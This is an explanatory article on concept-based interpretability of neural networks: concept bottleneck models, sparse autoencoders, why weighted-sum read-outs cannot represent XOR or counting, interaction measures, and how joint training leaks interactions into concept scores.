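# Interpretable models of non-linear relationships between concepts and neural network outputs

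## What are concepts, and what does adding them up assume?

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird species, through many layers of learned arithmetic. The numbers that pass between the layers, called activations, are not something a person can understand just by looking at them. Concept-based interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that instead explains the network's output in terms of concepts, which are properties a person can name or recognise, such as "striped" or "bone spur". For example, an explanation of one photograph might be that the bird is probably a cardinal because it has a red belly, a crested head and no hooked bill.

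Most concept-based explanations treat a network's output as a sum of concepts, each with a fixed weight. This is a fair account only if the output varies roughly linearly with the concepts.

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have, and a feature as one of the numerical values that represent the input. A feature is interpretable if its values track the presence or absence of a single concept. A concept score is the number a model assigns to a concept for one input. Scores can be hard (0 or 1) or soft (graded). A soft score is usually a probability, so 0.8 for "crested head" means an estimated 80% chance of a crest.

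*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turns soft scores into hard ones by using a threshold to round each probability to 0 or 1. When concepts are mutually exclusive, it sets the most probable one to 1 and the rest to 0. Rounding discards the degree of uncertainty, but according to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), people sometimes prefer hard scores because they are easier to correct by hand and avoid leakage, which is information in the scores that helps predict the output but is not part of the named concepts.

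### Concepts first, output second

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the standard design its name. Their motivating case is a radiologist who works with a model that grades arthritis from knee x-rays. She may want to ask whether the grade would change if the model had not registered a bone spur, and an ordinary network, which goes straight from pixels to grade, has no place where she could put that question. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts the concepts first and computes its output from the concept scores alone:

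$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

Here $x$ is the input, the concept encoder $g$ produces the concept scores, and the read-out $f$ turns those scores into the output $\hat{y}$. Other papers call $f$ the head, the label predictor or the task predictor. The scores are a bottleneck because $f$ receives no other information about $x$.

The radiologist can intervene by replacing a concept score by hand and recomputing the output. When Koh and colleagues simulated this on knee x-rays, replacing two of the ten scores with radiologists' values cut the model's root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. An intervention changes the model's score without changing anything in the patient. In their example, swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong swelling score can still improve the predicted grade, even though reducing the swelling would not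 change the arthritis.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two datasets, with a different form of the read-out $f$ for each. For 36,369 x-rays with ten graded clinical concepts, such as joint-space narrowing, $f$ was a small, non-linear neural network with three layers. For bird photographs, $f$ was a single linear layer. Later work tends to mention only the linear version. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) lists concept bottleneck models among the methods with a linear read-out, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) also describes the original formulation as linear. This is a fair description of common practice. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also notes that $f$ is usually linear, because a linear $f$ makes the links from concepts to labels easy to trace.

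Much of the later work uses the bird dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200), which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species with 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Each annotation came from a single crowdworker who was not a birding expert, and the workers often disagreed, for example over whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and kept the attributes that the vote marked as present in at least ten species, which left the 112 concepts now in common use. Because of the vote, every training photograph of a species has the same 112 labels, even where males and females look different.

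### Where the concepts come from

In a CBM, somebody fixes the list of concepts before training. For CUB-200 and the x-rays, people also labelled the examples, which is expensive. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that many recent CBMs use, in which a large language model proposes concepts from the class names, and a model trained on paired images and text scores how well each concept matches each image.

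The alternative is to search a trained network's activations for concepts that nobody listed. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input by way of an intermediate code. In an SAE that code can be much longer than the input, but training pushes nearly all of its entries to zero for any given input. If $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, the SAE approximates it as

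$$h \approx b + s_1(h)\,d_1 + s_2(h)\,d_2 + \dots + s_m(h)\,d_m$$

where each $d_i$ is a learned direction in the space of activations, $b$ is a constant, and $s_i(h)$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is never negative and mostly zero. To compute $s_i(h)$, the SAE takes a weighted sum of the activations and replaces any negative result with zero. Training balances the error of the approximation against a penalty on the strengths, and the penalty is what keeps the number of active features small.

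*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production language model at Anthropic. The paper's three SAEs had roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word), and their sum accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in text and in pictures, and another to discussions of brain science. A person or another language model names the features afterwards by looking at what makes them fire. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never fired over a sample of ten million tokens, so many features are never named.

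Which source is better depends on whether one already knows what to look for. Peng and colleagues report that SAEs did worse than simple baselines in two large evaluations on concepts chosen in advance, and argue that their strength is in finding concepts nobody had thought to specify. One model can also combine the two sources. *AnyBottle* (2026) builds a CBM from SAE features with a linear read-out and no concept annotations, choosing features that bring the CBM closer to an existing "teacher" model. If the teacher relies on a shortcut, the CBM will copy it.

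### The weighted sum

A linear read-out multiplies each concept score by a fixed weight and adds the results and a constant:

$$z = b + w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_kc_k$$

The $c_i$ are the concept scores, and the $w_i$ are the weights. $z$ is a logit, the unbounded score for a class before it is converted to a probability. For a yes-or-no question, the probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

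Take a read-out for the question "is this a northern cardinal?", with three concepts and invented numbers.

| | Score | Weight | Contribution | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red belly | 0.9 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| Crested head | 0.1 | +3.0 | +0.3 | +3.0 |
| Hooked bill | 0.1 | −4.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Constant | | | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Logit | | | −0.3 | +2.4 |
| Probability | | | 0.43 | 0.92 |

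The model narrowly predicts that the bird is not a cardinal. A birder sees in the photograph that the bird does have a crest, though it is lying flat, and sets "crested head" to 1. The concept's contribution rises from 0.3 to 3.0, which raises the logit by the same 2.7 and changes the prediction to cardinal.

This is easy to read because each concept has one weight, which a person can inspect before seeing any photograph, and because the contributions and the constant sum exactly to the logit. It also helps that the effect of correcting one concept does not depend on the others. Correcting the crest adds 2.7 whether or not the bird has a hooked bill. Adding up therefore assumes that each concept has a linear effect, so that going from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the logit as much as going from 0.8 to 0.9, and that no concept changes the effect of another.

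CUB-200 is an unusually easy case for this formula. After the majority vote, each species is a list of 112 zeros and ones. A linear read-out can give each species a weight of 2 on every concept that is 1 in its list, a weight of 0 on the others, and a constant equal to minus the number of 1s. The largest logit then always goes to the species whose list differs from the scores in the fewest places. As long as no two species share a list, this read-out will classify every species correctly when it receives correct concepts. A non-linear read-out might still help when the encoder makes mistakes, but a good result for a weighted sum on CUB-200 is weak evidence that weighted sums are enough elsewhere.

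Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model that Madsen and colleagues built at Guide Labs, uses the same formula. A concept module just before its final layer rewrites the network's internal state as a sum of labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts that the model learned on its own, and a remainder. The final layer is linear, so the logit of every possible output token splits exactly into contributions from those parts. The split would be exact even if the concepts were useless, because the remainder is by definition whatever the concepts fail to cover. How much of the logit comes from the labelled concepts therefore has to be measured. Madsen and colleagues randomly drop the remainder during training to reduce the model's reliance on it, and they report that the share passing through concepts grows as they train with more compute.

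### Why the logit and not the probability

The conversion from logit to probability is curved, which can make a linear read-out look non-linear. Suppose the bird in the example had a hooked-bill score of 0.9. The logit would start at −3.5, and correcting the crest would bring it to −0.8. The logit rises by 2.7, as it did for the first bird, but the probability goes from 0.03 to 0.31, a gain of 28 percentage points instead of 49. Anyone watching only the probability would conclude that the crest matters less on birds with hooked bills, although the read-out gives the crest the same weight whatever the bill score.

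With many classes, the probability of "cardinal" also depends on the logit for "tanager", because the softmax, the standard conversion from logits to probabilities, divides the exponential of each class's logit by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. *MetaSteer* (2026) shows for language models that the logarithm of a single probability equals the logit minus a term that all the classes share. Subtracting one class's log-probability from another's cancels this term and leaves the difference between their logits. In a linear read-out, this difference is again a weighted sum of the concept scores. A fair test of linearity therefore uses logits or differences between them, and *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) accordingly defines the read-out as the logit of the class probability given the concepts.

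Whether a read-out is linear depends on the kind of concept score it takes in as well as the kind of output. In some of their bird models, Koh and colleagues fed the read-out the concepts' logits instead of their probabilities. A read-out that is linear in the logits is non-linear in the probabilities, because adding one to a concept's logit raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but one of 0.95 only to 0.98. Using logits also makes it awkward to intervene by replacing a predicted concept with its true value, because there is no "true" logit. Koh and colleagues instead used the 5th percentile of the logits in the training data for an absent concept and the 95th for a present one. Feeding in probabilities made interventions work better, but raised the error without intervention from 19.9% to 22.4%.

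### Three places where non-linearity can sit

Much confusion in this literature comes from calling a model "non-linear" without saying which part is. One such part is $g$, the map from input to concepts. Recognising a crest from pixels takes a deep network, so nobody expects $g$ to be a weighted sum. This doesn't make $f$ harder to read, and making everything linear can do a good deal of harm. Tapli and colleagues note that many recent CBMs take an image's embedding (the list of numbers a pretrained network assigns to it), apply one linear map to get concept scores, and apply another to get classes. Two linear maps in a row are equivalent to a single linear map, so if the concept layer is wide enough, the model can classify as though the concepts were not there. Such models scored above 85% on a 100-class image dataset when their "concepts" were random strings of letters, and also when they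 were terms from Roman law. Tapli and colleagues propose adding a non-linear step inside the encoder. They call the result a non-linear CBM, although its read-out is still a weighted sum.

The way activations encode a concept can also be linear or non-linear. In the classic example of a linear encoding, from word embeddings, the vector for "queen" is close to the vector for "king" plus a fixed male-to-female direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the more general claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, and SAEs are built on it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong version, in which every feature is a clean and universal direction, almost certainly false for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate some concepts well over a useful range. *A Survey on the Linear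 Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that claims of linear representation are well defined only for a specific model, a location inside it, a definition of the feature and a dataset.

The third place is the path from concepts to output, the function $f$. "A non-linear relationship between concepts and outputs" refers to this path, and $f$ can be non-linear even when the other two places are linear. For example, Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Those activations are approximately a sum of features, but half of a non-linear network still lies between the features and the next word, so the features' effects on the output need not add up. A better encoder does not solve this either. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) points out that a linear read-out can fail on quite simple tasks even when every concept score is correct.

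## In what ways can an output depend on concepts non-linearly?

A weighted sum assumes that each concept has a linear effect on the output and that this effect doesn't depend on the other concepts. Either assumption can fail without the other. If only linearity fails, a person can still explain the output one concept at a time, using a curve instead of a weight for each concept. If concepts change one another's effects, the explanation has to include combinations of concepts, and there can be a great many of those.

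### Curved effects of a single concept

A threshold is a level at which an effect switches on. For example, a patient with a temperature of 37.2 °C is about as likely to have an infection as one at 36.5 °C, but a patient at 39 °C is much more likely to have one. Saturation is when an effect levels off. A few stripes make it much more likely that an animal is a zebra, but once the coat is clearly striped, further stripes barely raise the probability. In a U-shaped relationship, both extremes push the output in the same direction. For example, being very underweight or very overweight raises a person's risk of illness.

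A U-shape is the hardest of these relationships for a weighted sum to capture. Suppose a body-weight score $c$ is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the risk is $(c - 0.5)^2$. The best-fitting straight line is flat, so the concept gets a weight of zero even though it completely determines the risk. With a threshold or saturation, the weight at least has the right sign.

None of these curves can occur when the concept score is hard, meaning always 0 or 1. Such a score gives only two points on a graph, and a straight line passes through any two points. So with hard scores, all non-linearity comes from combinations of concepts.

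### Effects that depend on other concepts

*COCOLogic-V2* (Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) contains ten classification tasks built from rules about the objects in everyday photographs. The "Empty Seat" rule picks out photographs with a couch or chair and no person. This is an AND, because a seat matters only if nobody is there. "Either Dog or Car" is an exclusive OR (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two concepts is present. "Three of a Kind" requires counting, because the photograph must contain exactly three bowls or exactly three cups.

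A rule such as "the image contains exactly three bowls" can involve one concept or a combination of several, depending on which concepts we use. If the concept is the number of bowls, the output peaks when that number is three. If we instead use a concept for each position, such as "bowl on the left" and "bowl on the right", the effect of each concept depends on how many of the others are present.

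An output can also depend on the product of concepts. *Neural Concept Verifier* gives the example of crop yield as the product of rain and soil fertility, where extra rain does nothing for barren soil. For hard concepts, multiplication is the same as AND, because $c_1c_2$ is 1 only when both concepts are 1. If rain and fertility are positive, the logarithm of the yield is the sum of their logarithms. So whether two concepts combine non-linearly can depend on the scale of the output, as it did with logits and probabilities.

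A concept's effect can also depend on context. In an example from *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook on neural networks, an income of 1,500 is low except for someone under 30. Context can even reverse the sign of an effect. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) examined how a language model trained to judge film reviews scores the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". On their own, "never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative effect, but the pair has a strongly positive one. The model scores the whole sentence +0.98, and hiding "never" changes the score to −0.96. This example uses words rather than concepts, but a fixed weight for a concept such as "failure" couldn't capture the reversal either.

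### Why no weighted sum can represent XOR

Take "Either Dog or Car", with $c_1 = 1$ if there is a dog and $c_2 = 1$ if there is a car. A linear read-out computes $z = b + w_1c_1 + w_2c_2$ and answers "yes" if $z$ is above zero. To be right every time, it has to satisfy four inequalities:

| Photograph | Correct answer | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | $b < 0$ |
| Dog only | Yes | $b + w_1 > 0$ |
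| Car only | Yes | $b + w_2 > 0$ |
| Both | No | $b + w_1 + w_2 < 0$ |

Adding the requirements for "dog only" and "car only" gives $2b + w_1 + w_2 > 0$. Adding those for "neither" and "both" gives $2b + w_1 + w_2 < 0$. These contradict each other, so no choice of weights works.

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives a similar proof and credits the result to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who used it in 1969 to show a limit of single-layer perceptrons, early neural networks that decide by a weighted sum. It adds that the proof does not show that networks with several layers have the same limit.

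A linear read-out can get at most three of the four cases right. For example, with both weights at 2 and a constant of −1, it outputs "yes" whenever there is a dog or a car, which is wrong only when there are both. If the four cases are equally likely, its accuracy is therefore at most 75%. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) uses a similar benchmark, in which the inputs are random points in a square, the two concepts are whether each coordinate is above 0.5, and the label is their XOR. Each quarter of the square is equally likely, so no linear read-out of the hard concepts can exceed 75% accuracy.

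The maximum accuracy of a linear read-out can be much higher on other datasets, because with suitable weights it gets only the rarest of the four cases wrong. If only 2% of photographs contain both a dog and a car, and the other cases are more common, it can score 98%. A linear read-out can therefore have high overall accuracy without capturing the rule.

The same proof works for more ordinary rules. *Cause and Effect* (Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili, 2021) describes a diagnosis that requires symptoms A and B together, or C and D together, while mixed pairs such as A and C are not enough. The logit for a patient with A and B plus the logit for one with C and D is $2b + w_A + w_B + w_C + w_D$. The logits for a patient with A and C and a patient with B and D have the same sum. The rule requires the first sum to be positive and the second to be negative, which is impossible. No symptom counts against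 the diagnosis in this example, so the problem can arise even when no concept cancels out another the way the dog cancels out the car.

### Measuring an interaction

An interaction is the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. For two hard concepts and an output $f(c_1, c_2)$, it is

$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

The interaction equals $[f(1,1) - f(0,1)] - [f(1,0) - f(0,0)]$, which is the effect of adding the first concept when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. For any weighted sum, both effects equal $w_1$, so the interaction is zero.

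| $c_1$ | $c_2$ | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Interaction** | | **+1** | **−1** | **−2** |

An interaction is positive when the concepts' joint effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects, as in AND. OR has a negative interaction because the second concept adds nothing once the first is present. In XOR, adding a dog raises the output by 1 if there is no car and lowers it by 1 if there is one, so the interaction is −2.

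A linear read-out can make the right decision even when the interaction is non-zero. AND has an interaction of +1, but a read-out with two weights of 2 and a constant of −3 has a positive logit only when both concepts are present. *Neural Concept Verifier* lists "three out of five symptoms" among the relationships that linear classifiers cannot capture, but a read-out with a weight of 2 per symptom and a constant of −5 has a positive logit exactly when at least three symptoms are present. This read-out adds 2 for every symptom, although as symptoms accumulate, only the third changes the diagnosis. A linear read-out may therefore be good enough for making the decision but misleading about what difference each symptom made.

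With more than two concepts, measuring an interaction also requires specifying which other concepts are present. The general measure is called a discrete derivative, which *Faith-Shap* (2022) describes as the interaction of a set of concepts "in the presence of" another set. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) notes that when no other concept is present, the discrete derivative equals the Harsanyi dividend from game theory, which measures what a group of players achieves beyond what its smaller subgroups achieve.

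The interaction between two concepts can change sign or disappear depending on which others are present. Under the three-of-five rule, two symptoms have an interaction of +1 if exactly one of the other three is present, −1 if exactly two are, and 0 otherwise. A common way to get a single number is to average over these contexts, but here the positive and negative values cancel. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) points out that the Shapley interaction index, a widely used average of this kind, is zero for every pair under any "at least $k$ of $n$" rule of this sort, even though the pairs interact.

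Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, analyse a purer case, the three-way XOR, which is 1 when an odd number of three concepts is present. Any two of the concepts have an interaction of −2 when the third is absent and +2 when it is present, so the average is zero if the third is present half the time. Each concept's separate effect also averages to zero. Someone who checked only these averages would conclude that none of the concepts matters, although the three together determine the output. Aghilar and colleagues prove that several standard pairwise measures return zero here. Others return plus or minus a quarter, but these values are parts of the three-way effect.

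### Every function is a sum over subsets

The interaction is also the missing piece that makes a formula for two hard concepts exact:

$$f(c_1,c_2) = f(0,0) + [f(1,0)-f(0,0)]\,c_1 + [f(0,1)-f(0,0)]\,c_2 + I\,c_1c_2$$

Substituting the four possible inputs shows that this is true for any $f$. XOR, for example, is $c_1 + c_2 - 2c_1c_2$. The same construction works for $k$ hard concepts:

$$f(c_1,\dots,c_k) = \sum_{S} a_S \prod_{i \in S} c_i$$

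The sum runs over every subset $S$ of the concepts, including the empty one, whose product is 1 by convention. For any other subset, the product is 1 if all the concepts in $S$ are present and 0 otherwise.

We can find the coefficients by working from the smallest subsets of concepts to the largest. The constant is the output when no concept is present. The coefficient of a single concept is the output when only that concept is present, minus the constant. The coefficient of a pair is the output when just those two concepts are present, minus the constant and the two single coefficients. The coefficient of a larger subset is likewise the output when just its concepts are present, minus the constant and the coefficients of all the smaller subsets inside it. Each step has exactly one solution, so every function of $k$ hard concepts has exactly one such expansion.

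Kang and colleagues use this expansion and call it the Möbius transform. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), a set of workshop notes, proves the equivalent theorem for concepts coded as −1 and +1.

A set of $k$ concepts has $2^k$ subsets, so the expansion has $2^k$ coefficients, or 1,024 for ten concepts. Keeping only the constant, the single concepts and the pairs leaves $1 + 10 + 45 = 56$ coefficients, few enough for a person to read. The 112 concepts commonly used for the CUB-200 bird photographs form $112 \times 111 / 2 = 6{,}216$ pairs and about $5 \times 10^{33}$ subsets, and each of the 200 species needs its own coefficients. An unrestricted read-out can use all of these subsets, so reading concepts instead of pixels does not by itself make a model understandable.

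In practice, most of the coefficients may be negligible. Kang and colleagues computed complete expansions for models that diagnosed breast cancer, judged the sentiment of reviews and answered multiple-choice questions. Each model had about 20 inputs and therefore about a million coefficients. A few thousand coefficients were enough to reproduce the models' outputs almost perfectly, and in nearly all cases subsets of only a few inputs sufficed. This is encouraging for computing interactions, but an explanation with several thousand terms is still too long for anyone to take in.

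The number of terms also depends on the notation. "At least three of five symptoms" is six words long, but its expansion has 16 non-zero coefficients: +1 for each of the ten triples, −3 for each of the five groups of four, and +6 for all five together. An XOR of ten concepts needs 1,023 terms when the concepts are coded as 0 and 1. If both the concepts and the output are coded as +1 for false and −1 for true, the XOR is a single product. A readable non-linear read-out therefore has to exclude most of the possible terms or use a shorter notation for them.

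### Testing XOR and counting with perfect concepts

A linear read-out may fail because the concept scores are poor or because the output depends on the concepts non-linearly. To separate the two problems, *Neural Concept Verifier* reports an experiment that gives the read-out perfect concepts. Each image contains one to four shapes, each of which is a square or circle and is orange or blue. For every possible position in the list of shapes, the read-out receives correct information about whether a shape is present and, if so, its form and colour. The experiment compares a linear layer with a neural network that has one hidden layer of 16 units, using 80% of 5,000 random examples for training and the rest for testing.

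In the XOR task, an image belongs to class one if it contains "either an orange square or a blue circle". In the counting task, it belongs to class one if it contains exactly one blue shape.

| Read-out | XOR accuracy | Counting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 76.6% | 67.7% |
| Small neural network | 95.3% | 98.2% |

The neural network's results show that the concepts contain enough information for both tasks. The linear layer's 76.6% on XOR is close to the 75% ceiling, but that ceiling applies to two concepts with four equally likely cases, and these images are more complicated.

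A better comparison is a model that always gives the same answer. Suppose that all numbers of shapes are equally common, as are all four kinds of shape, and that images with both an orange square and a blue circle belong to class one. Then 76.6% of images belong to class one, and the linear layer did no better than always answering "class one". If images with both belong to class two, only 55.7% of images belong to class one, and the linear layer learned a fair amount. The wording of the task allows either reading, although the exact match between 76.6% and the linear layer's score is suspicious.

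For counting, always answering "class two" would score 59.4% under the same assumptions about the shapes. A linear read-out that answers "class one" when there is at most one blue shape would score 76.6%, because it would be wrong only on images with no blue shapes. The trained layer scored only 67.7%, so its score partly reflects how it was trained, as well as what a weighted sum can represent. Still, even 76.6% is far below the neural network's 98.2%.

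Steinmann and colleagues ran a similar comparison on real photographs, also with the true object labels as concepts. On photographs that narrowly fail a rule, such as one with both a dog and a car, a linear read-out was right 44.1% of the time and a small neural network 94.3%. The linear read-out still scored 94.0% overall, averaged over positive and negative examples, because most negative photographs contain none of the relevant objects and are easy to reject.

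### Could better concepts make the relationship linear?

*Neural Concept Verifier* also raises an objection to its own argument: any task is linear given the right concepts. With a concept for "exactly one blue object", the counting task needs only one weight. For XOR, two new concepts are enough: one for images with an orange square but no blue circle, and one for images with a blue circle but no orange square. The subset expansion shows that this always works for hard concepts, because every function of them is a weighted sum of their products, and each product can be counted as a new concept.

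The paper gives three reasons against relying on more specific concepts such as "exactly one blue object". First, they are often much harder to detect. An encoder can recognise "blue" from a patch of colour, but for "exactly one blue object" it has to find all the objects and count the blue ones. Second, concepts tend to become less interpretable as they become more specific. Third, somebody has to tailor them to each task. For example, "exactly one blue object" is of no use for the XOR task.

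Taken to its limit, the objection would allow a concept called "cardinal" with a weight of 1 in the read-out for cardinals. That read-out would be linear but would explain nothing, because the encoder would make the whole decision in a way nobody can follow. Combined concepts also make interventions awkward. Someone who corrects the colour of one shape also has to correct "exactly one blue object" and "exactly two blue objects". A program could update these automatically, but it would need the non-linear rule that the combined concepts were meant to avoid.

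The reply about tailoring is weaker when a new kind of concept is useful for many tasks. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a model that finds the objects in an image, scores the concepts for each object and for the whole image, and can pass the number of times each concept is active to a linear read-out. These counts help with any rule of the form "at least two dogs", but they don't solve "exactly two dogs", because a weighted count can only rise or only fall as dogs are added.

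Whether a combined concept is interpretable depends on the combination. "Red belly" is an AND of a colour and a body part, and it is easy to understand. If a combination has a familiar name and an encoder can detect it reliably, adding it as a concept is probably the simplest solution, but most of the 6,216 pairs of bird attributes have no such name.

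## What goes wrong when concepts are forced into a weighted sum?

If an output depends on combinations of concepts but the concept list doesn't include those combinations, a weighted sum can only approximate the output. This usually makes the model less accurate. Sometimes the model stays accurate because training has encoded the combinations in the concept scores, and then the concepts' names no longer describe what the scores contain.

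### Lost accuracy

*Neural Concept Verifier* compares a linear read-out with a neural network on five image datasets. Both receive scores from the same concept encoder, so the difference in accuracy comes from the read-out.

| Dataset | Linear read-out | Neural network | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOLogic | 58.84% | 70.09% | 11.25 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 89.12% | 97.83% | 8.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.42% | 79.29% | 3.87 |
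| CLEVR-Hans3 | 95.44% | 98.13% | 2.69 |
| ImageNet-1k | 68.59% | 69.02% | 0.43 |

The COCOLogic figures are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy within each class so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

The two largest gaps occur where human-written rules define the classes. COCOLogic is the predecessor of COCOLogic-V2. The CLEVR-Hans datasets, one with seven classes and the other with three, contain computer-generated scenes of geometric objects. One class requires a small cube and a small metal sphere. If the scores give size and shape separately, a weighted sum cannot determine whether "small" and "cube" describe the same object.

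The classes in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1k are ordinary categories, such as coffee mugs, and the encoder for these photographs uses a vocabulary of 10,000 entries taken from image captions. A list that long probably contains a near-synonym for many of the classes, so one large weight determines most of the class's score and interactions add little. This is a mild form of using "cardinal" as a concept for recognising cardinals.

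An ordinary network that goes straight from pixels to classes scores 98.71% on CLEVR-Hans7, 9.6 points above the linear read-out. Switching to a neural read-out recovers 8.7 of those points. On ImageNet-1k, an ordinary network scores 76.01%, 7.4 points above the linear read-out, and the neural read-out recovers only 0.4. So on ImageNet-1k most of the loss seems to come from the concept scores, and a better read-out would barely help. The comparison is rough because the ordinary networks don't share the concept models' image encoders.

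The paper's supplement mentions a hidden layer of 512 units in its description of the linear read-out for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1k, which a linear read-out does not need. If that layer included a non-linear step, the "linear" scores for these two datasets would be too high and the gaps too small.

A more flexible read-out can also fit more accidental correlations in its training data. *Neural Concept Verifier* tests this with versions of CLEVR-Hans in which an irrelevant property, such as a cube being grey, is correlated with one class in the training and validation images but not in the test images. On the seven-class dataset, accuracy falls from validation to test by 7.4 points for the neural read-out and 5.1 for the linear one. On the three-class dataset, it falls by 3.7 and 5.1 points respectively. The neural read-out still has the higher test accuracy on both datasets, so its flexibility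 helps here, but it does not reliably protect against shortcuts.

### How an interaction leaks into the scores

In that comparison, the concept encoder stayed fixed while the read-outs trained. Many CBMs instead train the encoder and the read-out together, by minimising

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{concept loss}$$

The task loss penalises wrong outputs, the concept loss penalises concept scores that are far from their labels, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Joint training can therefore change a concept score to make the read-out more accurate, even if the score then describes the concept less accurately.

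No linear read-out of hard concepts can represent the rule "Either Dog or Car". If, early in training, the read-out has two positive weights and outputs "yes" whenever there is a dog or a car, it is wrong on photographs with both. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the slope of the task loss with respect to the dog score is $w_1(p - y)$, where $w_1$ is the weight on the dog score, $p$ is the predicted probability of "yes", and $y$ is the correct answer, which is 0 for these photographs. The slope is positive, so training lowers the dog score on these photographs, and it lowers the car score for the same reason.

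The encoder is a deep network that processes the whole photograph, so it can lower the dog score only when there is also a car. The concept loss pushes the score back up, but if $\lambda$ is small, a fall from 0.99 to 0.60 costs little. On photographs with only one of the two objects, the read-out needs a higher logit, so training raises the score of the object that is absent. Meanwhile the weights and the constant adjust to the new scores. The process could end with these invented numbers:

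| Photograph | Dog score | Car score | Logit: 20 × (dog + car) − 26 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.01 | −25.6 | No |
| Dog only | 0.99 | 0.40 | +1.8 | Yes |
| Car only | 0.40 | 0.99 | +1.8 | Yes |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 | −2.0 | No |

All four outputs are correct. Every concept score is also on the right side of 0.5, so checking concept accuracy after rounding would reveal no mistakes. But the scores now encode the interaction between dogs and cars, because the dog score is 0.99 when a dog is alone and 0.60 when a car is also present.

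These scores can give a lower training loss than accurate ones. Suppose the four cases are equally common and the concept loss is the sum of the cross-entropies for the two concepts. With accurate scores of 0.01 and 0.99, a linear read-out does best by giving every photograph a probability of 0.5, and the total loss is about $0.69 + 0.02\lambda$. With the scores in the table, the total loss is about $0.11 + 0.52\lambda$, which is lower whenever $\lambda$ is below about 1.17.

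The resulting explanation is wrong. Both concepts have a weight of +20, which suggests that a dog always counts in favour of "yes". Interventions can also make a correct output wrong. If a photograph shows a dog and a car and a person corrects the dog score from 0.60 to 1, the logit rises from −2 to +6 and the output changes from a correct "no" to an incorrect "yes". If the photograph shows only a dog and the person corrects the car score from 0.40 to 0, the logit falls from +1.8 to −6.2 and the output changes from a correct "yes" to an incorrect "no".

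Rounding the scores before they reach the read-out would close this channel, but as long as the rounded scores are correct, accuracy falls back to at most 75%.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish concepts-task leakage, where a concept's score carries extra information about the output, from interconcept leakage, where it carries extra information about other concepts. They measure both with information theory. The mutual information $I(a;b)$ is the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$, in bits. If $\hat{c}_i$ is the predicted score for concept $i$, $c_i$ is its true label and $y$ is the correct output, the simplest way to write the two kinds of leakage is as a surplus over what the true label would give:

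$$\text{concepts-task leakage} = I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)$$

$$\text{interconcept leakage} = I(\hat{c}_i; c_j) - I(c_i; c_j)$$

For "Either Dog or Car" with four equally common cases, knowing whether there is a dog gives no information about the correct output or about whether there is a car, so both subtracted terms are zero. But the dog score in the table is different in each case (0.01, 0.99, 0.40 and 0.60), so it is enough to determine both the output and whether there is a car. Each kind of leakage is therefore one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no quantity.

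Parisini and colleagues report that their leakage scores strongly predict how models behave under interventions. This is expected, since replacing a concept's predicted value by hand deletes any extra information it carried. They also find substantial leakage in concept embedding models under every training setting they tried. These models represent each concept by learned vectors, which can hold far more extra information than a single number between 0 and 1. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes another information-theoretic measure of what concept representations encode beyond the named concepts.

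Parisini and colleagues also investigate what causes leakage. Work on f-CBM, a model that gives each concept its own curve, cites their study for the point that a read-out of the wrong form can cause it. An incomplete list of concepts can also cause it. If leg colour helps identify a bird species but is missing from the list, joint training can encode it in the score for "red belly".

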